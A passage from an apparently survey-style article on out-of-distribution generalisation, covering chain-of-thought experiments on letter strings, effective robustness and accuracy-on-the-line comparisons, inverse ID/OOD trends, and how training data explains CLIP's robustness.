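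Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public fine-tuning dataset. On a task about the emotional tone of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 85% with reworded templates from the task's own domain and 48% with those from other domains. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the scores were 69% and 36%. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model was trained on FlanV2.

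A gap between in-domain and cross-domain scores on this test is also weak evidence for a link between sentence structure and subject. A template counted as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. If a model's accuracy varies between templates for any reason, reworded versions of the templates that worked will probably score higher than reworded versions of those that failed.

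### Step-by-step reasoning on letter strings

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, still works on problems unlike those in training. They trained models from scratch on artificial problems to rule out any influence from earlier pretraining.

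Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a list of operations to perform on it. Rotation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. Shift moves the first letter to the end. To rotate and then shift APPL, a model should write NCCY as the intermediate step and CCYN as the answer. A response counts as correct only if every intermediate step and the answer are right.

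**New tasks.** Models scored 100% on the pairs of operations in their training data. But a model trained on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate scored 0.01% on shift–shift, although shift appeared in two of those pairs. The model scored 0% on pairs that included an operation absent from training.

The models tended to continue with a sequence of operations from their training. For example, a model trained only on rotation followed by shift was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It got the first step right (UHFC) but then shifted the letters to get HFCU instead of rotating them again to get HUSP. The models could also reach correct answers through wrong steps. Rotation and shift give the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order got every answer right on the other, but every intermediate step wrong. When Zhao and colleagues replaced rotation with reversal, for which the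 order does matter, the model got no answers right.

In the training set for the shift–shift test, every problem that begins with shift continues with rotate, so the model can ignore the name of the second operation in those problems. Two operations form only four pairs, and leaving out any one of them creates such a correlation. The experiment shows that models learn this correlation, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot combine operations in general. A fairer test would use dozens of operations and include most of their pairs in training.

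The model quickly learned the missing pair when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data came from it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But one would expect the same result if the model already knew both operations and only needed evidence that they could occur together.

Accuracy also fell to 0% when the strings contained new letters or new combinations of familiar letters. Some of this failure is unavoidable, because the training data don't show what rotation does to a letter they don't contain. But the shift operation only reorders letters, and a model trained on strings of the letters A to M still turned NNNQ into AACE instead of NNQN.

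A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, and its answers still tended to have four letters. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed on problems with more or fewer steps, often because they padded or trimmed their reasoning to the length used in training. Packing the training text into blocks that exposed the model to a range of lengths improved its performance on new string lengths.

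**New formats.** The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompts. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more symbols, and insertions reduced it the most. Changes to the letters or operation names lowered accuracy more than changes elsewhere. Some edits alter the problem as well as its format. For example, deleting one of two operations leaves a one-step problem, so part of the loss comes from changes in length.

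Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is pattern matching bounded by the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that a model's test error is at most the sum of its training error, 2BΔ and a term for sampling error. B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The theorem doesn't imply that a model will fail under shift, because it only sets an upper limit on error. If training contained none of the test problems, as with shift–shift, then Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the largest possible loss.

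### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in all the models they trained, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The range of sizes matters because tiny models may not behave like large ones. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. The table shows how often each got the whole chain right.

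| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Both operations new | 0% | 0% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09% | 0.22% |

This makes it unlikely that the failures are due to small size alone. However, the two pretrained models were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, about 3 million examples of one narrow kind of problem. Such training may make a model brittle. The models had also not learned this notation in pretraining, since their answers to the letter problems were random before fine-tuning. The results show that a large model can become as brittle as a small one when its training on a task is narrow. They are much weaker evidence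 of how a large model reasons on tasks that its training covers in many forms.

### When steps lead back to familiar problems

The second objection is that writing out steps can turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has learned to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add, but has not been trained on multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit. The model can work out 7 × 26, which is OOD, using only the kinds of steps that were in its training: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

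They prove that the error of a chain is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last step if all the earlier steps were right. This is an ordinary target error in the sense of Ben-David and colleagues, so it is small if the model does well in training and the last steps resemble its training data. The second comes from earlier mistakes, which can lead the model to a different last step from the correct one.

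How fast these mistakes grow depends on two quantities. Let φ limit how much a change in a question can change the model's answer, and let δ limit how much changes in earlier questions and answers can alter the next question. When φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the bound on accumulated error for a chain of K steps is proportional to

1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

For ten steps, this sum is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, 9 if φδ is 1, and 511 if φδ is 2. Without such limits, accumulated error can be as large as the loss allows, even for a model that is almost right on each question.

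These results contradict the broad claim that step-by-step reasoning cannot go beyond the training distribution, but not the experiments, because the theory assumes that the correct way to break down a problem is available when the model is used. The theory also treats each step as a separate question, so the answer does not depend on what came before. In the shift–shift test, both steps were familiar operations on four letters, so a model that handled them separately could have solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues' models had learned whole sequences and did not separate the steps. Zhang, Dong and colleagues leave open what happens when a model has to learn the steps and how to choose them at the same time, as do the models in these experiments and most language models.

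### Learning functions from a prompt

The same approach works for in-context learning. Researchers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many small prediction tasks. Each prompt contains n pairs of x and y from one unknown function, with some noise in y, and then a new x for which the model has to predict y.

The Bayesian predictor has the lowest average error on the pretraining mixture. It weights each possible function by how common it was in pretraining and how well it fits the example pairs in the prompt. Suppose 90% of pretraining tasks use y = x and 10% use y = −x, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. If a prompt gives the example x = 1, y = −1, the weight on y = −x rises from 10% to only about 45%. After five such examples, it is above 99.9%. But y = x² never appeared in pretraining, so its weight stays at zero however many examples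 the prompt contains.

Language models may behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which models that had to learn a new function from a prompt often used a similar function from pretraining instead.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, analysed mixtures of functions with different degrees of smoothness. Smoother functions are easier to learn from a few points. They proved that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining tasks comes arbitrarily close to the Bayesian predictor. Its expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is then at most a constant times

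n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where β is the smoothness of the test functions and d is the number of input variables. With one input variable, ten times as many examples reduce this limit by a factor of 6.3 when β is 2 and 7.7 when β is 4. The model achieves these rates without being told how smooth the function is. No method can achieve a faster rate, even if it knows the test distribution.

The guarantee still holds if some functions are more common in testing than in pretraining. In the underlying bound, a shift affects only the error from imperfect pretraining. It multiplies that error by √(χ² + 1), where χ² measures how far the test mixture departs from the pretraining mixture. For example, if one type of task makes up 1% of pretraining but all of the test, χ² is 99 and the multiplier is 10. More pretraining and a larger model can offset this, but larger shifts require more of both.

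In simulations, Ma and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on prompts with 30 examples each. Its error was lower on smoother functions, as predicted, and was about the same with and without a shift.

The proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, which nobody can guarantee for a real network, and it does not establish how large the model or the pretraining set must be. It also covers only numerical prediction with independent examples. Most importantly, χ² is finite only if every kind of function in the test also occurred in pretraining. The theorem therefore covers changes in the frequencies of pretraining tasks, but not tasks missing from pretraining, such as Zhao and colleagues' held-out operations.

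## Comparisons of many models on shifted test sets

Training a model on a planted correlation shows that the correlation can cause a failure, but it doesn't measure how well the models people already use cope with ordinary shifts. To measure that, researchers collect many trained models and score each one on a standard test set from the training distribution and on a shifted test set. They plot the two scores against each other, with one point per model. If the points lie close to a line, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on the shifted one. A model well above the line is more robust than its standard accuracy predicts. Like other comparisons of finished models, the plot cannot show where that extra robustness comes from.

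### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that higher accuracy on the old test set almost perfectly predicted higher accuracy on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that accuracy dropped on the new set because researchers had overfitted the old one by tuning their models to it year after year. If they had, the newest models should have improved only on the old set. People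 do about equally well on both sets, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognise. Small differences in how the two sets were built were apparently enough to cause the drop.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and needed a way to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

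Their answer was to compare each model with what the trend predicts. Let acc₁(f) be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted test. A curve β, fitted to ordinary models, gives the expected shifted accuracy for any standard accuracy. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, however accurate it is. Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness as the change a robustness method makes to a particular model's accuracy on the shifted test set.

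An invented example shows why both effective and relative robustness matter. Suppose a shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected shifted accuracy is 66.7% (odds of 2 to 1). A model with 70% standard accuracy has an expected shifted accuracy of 53.8%. Now suppose a robustness method turns the first model into one that scores 70% on the standard test and 60% on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is 60 − 53.8 = 6.2 points, which looks like a success. But its relative robustness is 60 − 66.7 = −6.7 points, and the original model was more accurate on both tests.

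Something similar happened with models trained on adversarial inputs. On a test of whether models stay correct across neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Most of the robustness methods in the comparison gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Many of them did help with synthetic corruptions, but success there was at best a weak guide to success on unmodified photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that helped little. On ImageNetV2 and similar test sets, the best such models had an effective robustness of 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million images scored 1.1 points, while another trained on the same images scored −0.23, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. (CLIP, which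 OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, later rose much further above the ImageNet trend.)

The way researchers choose test images can also change the shape of the trend. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet50 network misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and scores climb steeply among more accurate models, so the trend bends sharply at that network's accuracy.

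### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and a wider range of shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*. They applied the probit transform to both axes. It converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution falls, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Many of the trends were almost perfectly straight on these axes, whereas on untransformed axes a trend has to bend as it approaches 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

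| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes from another source, CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
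| Computer-drawn objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Methods as different as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of similar training images, and modern neural networks fell on the same CIFAR-10 line. Training for longer, changing a model's settings or using from 1% to 80% of the training images only moved a model along that line. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on both tests but left effective robustness at zero.

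These trends are far more regular than Ben-David and colleagues' bound requires, since the bound allows any pattern within its limit. Miller and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on one test closely predicted its accuracy on the other, even though the two accuracies differed a lot.

Pretraining sometimes changed the trend. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate but followed the same trend as models without pretraining, while those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different one. Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. These models lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test than the trend predicts, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting peculiarities of the CIFAR-10 training set. They still lost some accuracy, so the rebuilt test is probably also a little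 harder for current methods.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The shifted test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this variation.

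### Why a line might appear

To explain the trends, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the answer y is +1 or −1, equally often. Given y, the input x is normally distributed with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear rule computes the score θ·x from a list of weights θ, which we can scale to length 1. The score has mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ, so the probit of the rule's accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

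Now let the shift multiply μ by α, add a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiply σ by γ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ).

The first term is the old probit times α/γ, a factor that is the same for every rule. The second term differs between rules but is usually small, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With d dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d is 100,000. Linear rules therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9% and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

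Miller and colleagues used this analysis to explain one of their exceptions. Random noise of equal strength in every direction gave one of the weakest linear trends on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so this noise changes the shape of the data as well as its spread. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This supports the explanation for noise, but it doesn't explain why fog or a new set of photographs also produces a linear trend.

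The argument also requires that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with what the models have learned. Shortcuts violate this condition. In the earlier example with two noisy features, feature 2 is the more reliable one in training and then changes sign. Three linear rules for that problem give the opposite of accuracy on the line:

| Weights on features 1 and 2 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after feature 2 flips |
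|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 and 1 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

### When better models do worse

Researchers agreed that such reversals were possible in theory, but the large comparisons had rarely found one. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that researchers had been looking at the wrong selection of models.

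They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They retrained each network's last layer with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models in total. They also used a training method that fits 24 versions of the last layer at once and penalises overlap in the features they use. When they plotted the results separately for each network, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

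Teney and colleagues then excluded most of their data, keeping only the conventionally trained models that had made ten passes, and put all ten networks on one plot. The reversal disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported in an earlier comparison. Differences between networks had hidden a trade-off that developed as each one trained.

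The reversal is easiest to see among models trained with the special method, which is designed to find unusual solutions. Conventionally trained models showed it too, but over such a narrow range of ID accuracy that it is hard to see. Using only conventional methods, Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where they are expected because the dataset was built with misleading backgrounds. Another was a collection of paper abstracts, in which a model trained on papers from one period assigns papers from another to 172 subject areas.

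They say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. Their main practical point is that developers usually keep the version of a model with the best ID accuracy, and so discard the most robust versions when there is a trade-off. However, the trade-off is not a fixed limit, since on Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task beat the best results in this experiment on both tests.

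Mislabelled training data can also reverse the trend, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They used satellite images in which the region of the world correlated with the label, and corrupted the training labels with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models and compared three situations:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
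|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The models with an imperfect fit came from stopping training early, penalising large weights more heavily or using narrower networks. These measures restored a positive trend, though it was weaker than the original. In these datasets, neither the spurious correlation nor the label noise alone was enough to reverse the trend.

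The explanation involves memorisation. A model can fit a wrong label only by using details of the example that are irrelevant to the right answer, so its weights on irrelevant features grow. Suppose that a linear model puts a weight of 0.1 on each of k irrelevant features, and that a shift moves each feature against its weight by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift then lowers an example's score by 0.05k on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1√k. If the example's original score was 1, the model misclassifies it about 6% of the time with 10 irrelevant features and about 94% of the time with 40. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version for linear models.

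More data does not always improve OOD accuracy. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the researchers' simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Like the margin results, these findings depend on a perfect fit to the training data, so they are more relevant to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

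### What averages hide

A positive trend across a whole test set can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. Suppose that model B is more accurate than model A on the standard test. On 77% of the shifted examples, A scores 75% and B scores 73%. On the other 23%, A scores 40% and B scores 70%. B's overall shifted accuracy is 72.3% and A's is 67.0%, so B looks more robust even though it is slightly less accurate on the larger group.

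In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for such subsets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. They evaluated each subset on models not used in the search.

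Their most striking result came from models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across all the test images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 (77%), it was −0.60. The researchers also found a correlation below −0.3 on nearly half of the test set in a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, but on only 6% in PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs.

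An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find them, so the checks matter. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversals. The reversals also persisted, with a different strength, when the algorithm and the evaluation used different families of network. These checks do not establish Salaudeen and colleagues' conclusion that spurious correlations are responsible. Systematic labelling errors in the shifted test could also cause the reversals, because more accurate models would disagree with the wrong labels more often. The X-ray subset did contain more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, but the researchers could not get consistent descriptions of what the selected natural photographs had in common.

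A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is at stake. In *MIT EECS's Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 does not establish this, since it describes a tendency across many models, not the rank of the best one. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their main claim. They first wrote that the overall trend "is often" an artifact of averaging, then changed this to "can be" in the conference version.

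*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives an example with a known misleading cue, which involves actors and correlates with the label in a text-classification dataset. The test has three parts, in which the cue is absent, agrees with the label or contradicts it. Ordinary training reached 75.9%, 87.0% and 57.4% respectively, while invariant risk minimisation reached 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. Ordinary training's unweighted average is 3 points higher, but it is almost 10 points worse where the cue contradicts the label.

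Several methods try to predict a model's performance on unlabelled shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail when the shifted groups come from a strong spurious correlation. When the groups were the categories in PACS, five methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

The many benchmarks on which accuracy does lie on a line may show that harmful shortcuts are rare under realistic shifts. Or, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, these benchmarks may lack the shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. To tell which is true, researchers would need a representative sample of the shifts that models meet in use, but they have chosen datasets because they were available or because models were known to fail on them.

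These comparisons are harder to apply to models trained on web data, because it is unclear which test counts as ID. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that process both images and text, without training them on the benchmarks. Accuracy on the selected subsets now rose with accuracy on the standard tests, with correlations of at least 0.62. They caution against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both test sets may have been OOD for these models, or the models may have trained on both.

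### Language models

Early comparisons of language models found less regular patterns than the ImageNet comparisons. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues assembled BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five language tasks, and fine-tuned pretrained models on them. They described three typical relations between ID and OOD performance rather than a single linear one.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on others. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on one of two natural language inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on the other and on six more. The table shows the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

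| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT performs at chance on PAWS, where sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. On MNLI alone, OPT would appear to have learned the task well and to be slightly more robust than OLMo 2.

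Comparing raw scores across models can still make the tests look more alike than they are, because a generally better model tends to score higher on all of them. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model through fine-tuning and removed the influence of its ID accuracy. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on that test from ID accuracy at the same point in training. The residual is the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. If the curves predict 75% on one test and 60% on another, and the model scores 79% and 57%, the residuals are +4 and −3 points. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals over the course of training. It is positive if the model tends to score above both curves at the same time, and negative if it tends to score above one when it is below the other.

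A residual is much like effective robustness, except that its baseline comes from other points in the same model's training instead of from other models. If robustness were a single property, the partial correlations should be mostly positive, but Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the trend was no clearer in larger models.

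Some of this inconsistency may be noise. Several models scored close to 50% on several tests, and residuals from near-chance accuracy are mostly noise. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reached only 61.2% on MNLI even after fine-tuning on it, so it had barely learned the task. The partial correlations also come from only three training runs per model.

The experiments cover one task, models of up to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. Most people now use the largest models very differently. Boglioni and colleagues also could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Their checks were mostly inconclusive but suggested that the models had not simply memorised the answers.

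## Experiments that change the training data of web-scale image models

CLIP is far more robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, but it differs from earlier models in its training images, its use of captions and its training objective. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers have trained new models on altered datasets.

### CLIP and the ImageNet trend

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, together on 400 million captioned images from the web to match each image with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest, so it needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

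On seven natural shifts, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. Their advantage was especially large on drawings. One CLIP model scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of the same classes. Ordinary models with similar ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score at most about 14% on the sketches. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models outside natural shifts.

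Most of the advantage also disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They left the image network unchanged and trained a new classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. The only clear improvement was on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set. A classifier that uses features learned from the web is therefore not necessarily robust.

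### Captions, objective or images

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the phrases used in testing and the training objective. They ruled out size because more data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness (accuracy above the trend), as earlier comparisons had found.

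"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then compared models trained on the photographs with these captions to models trained on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both sets showed roughly the same trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift, well below CLIP's. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

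Another experiment used 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robust models. The researchers first trained a network on the photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. Captions still supplied the labels, but the model did not have to learn any language. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection.

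Changing the test phrases sometimes appeared to increase effective robustness, but only because it made the model less accurate. In the earlier example of a shift that halves the odds of being right, a model with 80% standard accuracy scores 66.7% under shift. If it replaced half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes, its scores would fall to about 40% and 33%. The trend predicts only 25% under shift for a model with 40% standard accuracy, so the model would gain about 8 points of effective robustness despite doing worse on both tests. Finally, training objectives similar to CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness when applied to ImageNet photographs.

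Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments support the claim that the images matter, but they did not vary diversity separately from the images' other properties. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six public sources of captioned web images and found that robustness depended heavily on the shift, with no source best overall. Mixing sources gave robustness between that of the separate sources. The benefit seems to come from a match between particular training images and particular tests more than from diversity in general.

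### Removing images that resemble the tests

Web training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data contains test images or near copies of them. In domain contamination, it contains images of the same kind, such as other sketches when the test set consists of sketches, but no copies of the test images.

Radford and colleagues checked 35 test datasets for examples that also appeared in CLIP's training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They could not confirm that their software had found every copy among the 400 million training images.

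Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. OpenAI's training set is private, so they used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed redundant images to leave about 200 million. CLIP models trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of sketches that had near copies in the training data, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart. This comparison alone cannot show that the similar images helped, because unusual sketches may also be harder to recognise.

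The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that match. This left no test image more similar to anything in LAION than to its closest match in ImageNet. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to every version of the dataset.

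| Images removed from training | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million similar to any of six tests | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A standard ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing near copies of the test images from CLIP's training data reduced its lead over that prediction from about 36 points to 31. Roughly 85% of the lead remained, so the near copies cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

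But the training set still contained many sketches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch, because they would have needed a nearly perfect classifier and a clear definition of a sketch. They were unsure, for example, whether to count tattoos or small drawings on photographed objects.

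### Removing a whole domain

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) divided LAION by texture into photographs and renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. Images that kept the fine texture of real objects counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Images with elements of both, or of neither, counted as ambiguous.

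One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, and the group used 13,000 of them to train classifiers. They set the classifiers to accept an image only when very confident, so that about 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correct. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also counted renditions with the classifiers' standard, less cautious settings:

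| Training set | Renditions, cautious setting | Renditions, standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| LAION without redundant images | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION after the 2023 study's removal for all six tests | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The 2023 procedure had therefore left most of the renditions in place. The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They used the classifiers to remove renditions from five test sets of photographs and photographs from seven test sets of renditions, then tested the models on the images that remained.

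| Training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images in the training data with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. Domain contamination, the presence of renditions in the training data, therefore explains much of CLIP's success on renditions.

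For shifts between photographs, however, CLIP kept its full effective robustness after training on natural images alone. This was true on ImageNetV2, on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. This part of CLIP's lead does not depend on drawings, but it could still come from another kind of domain contamination, because nobody filtered photographs taken from odd angles out of the training set.

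### Mixing photographs and renditions

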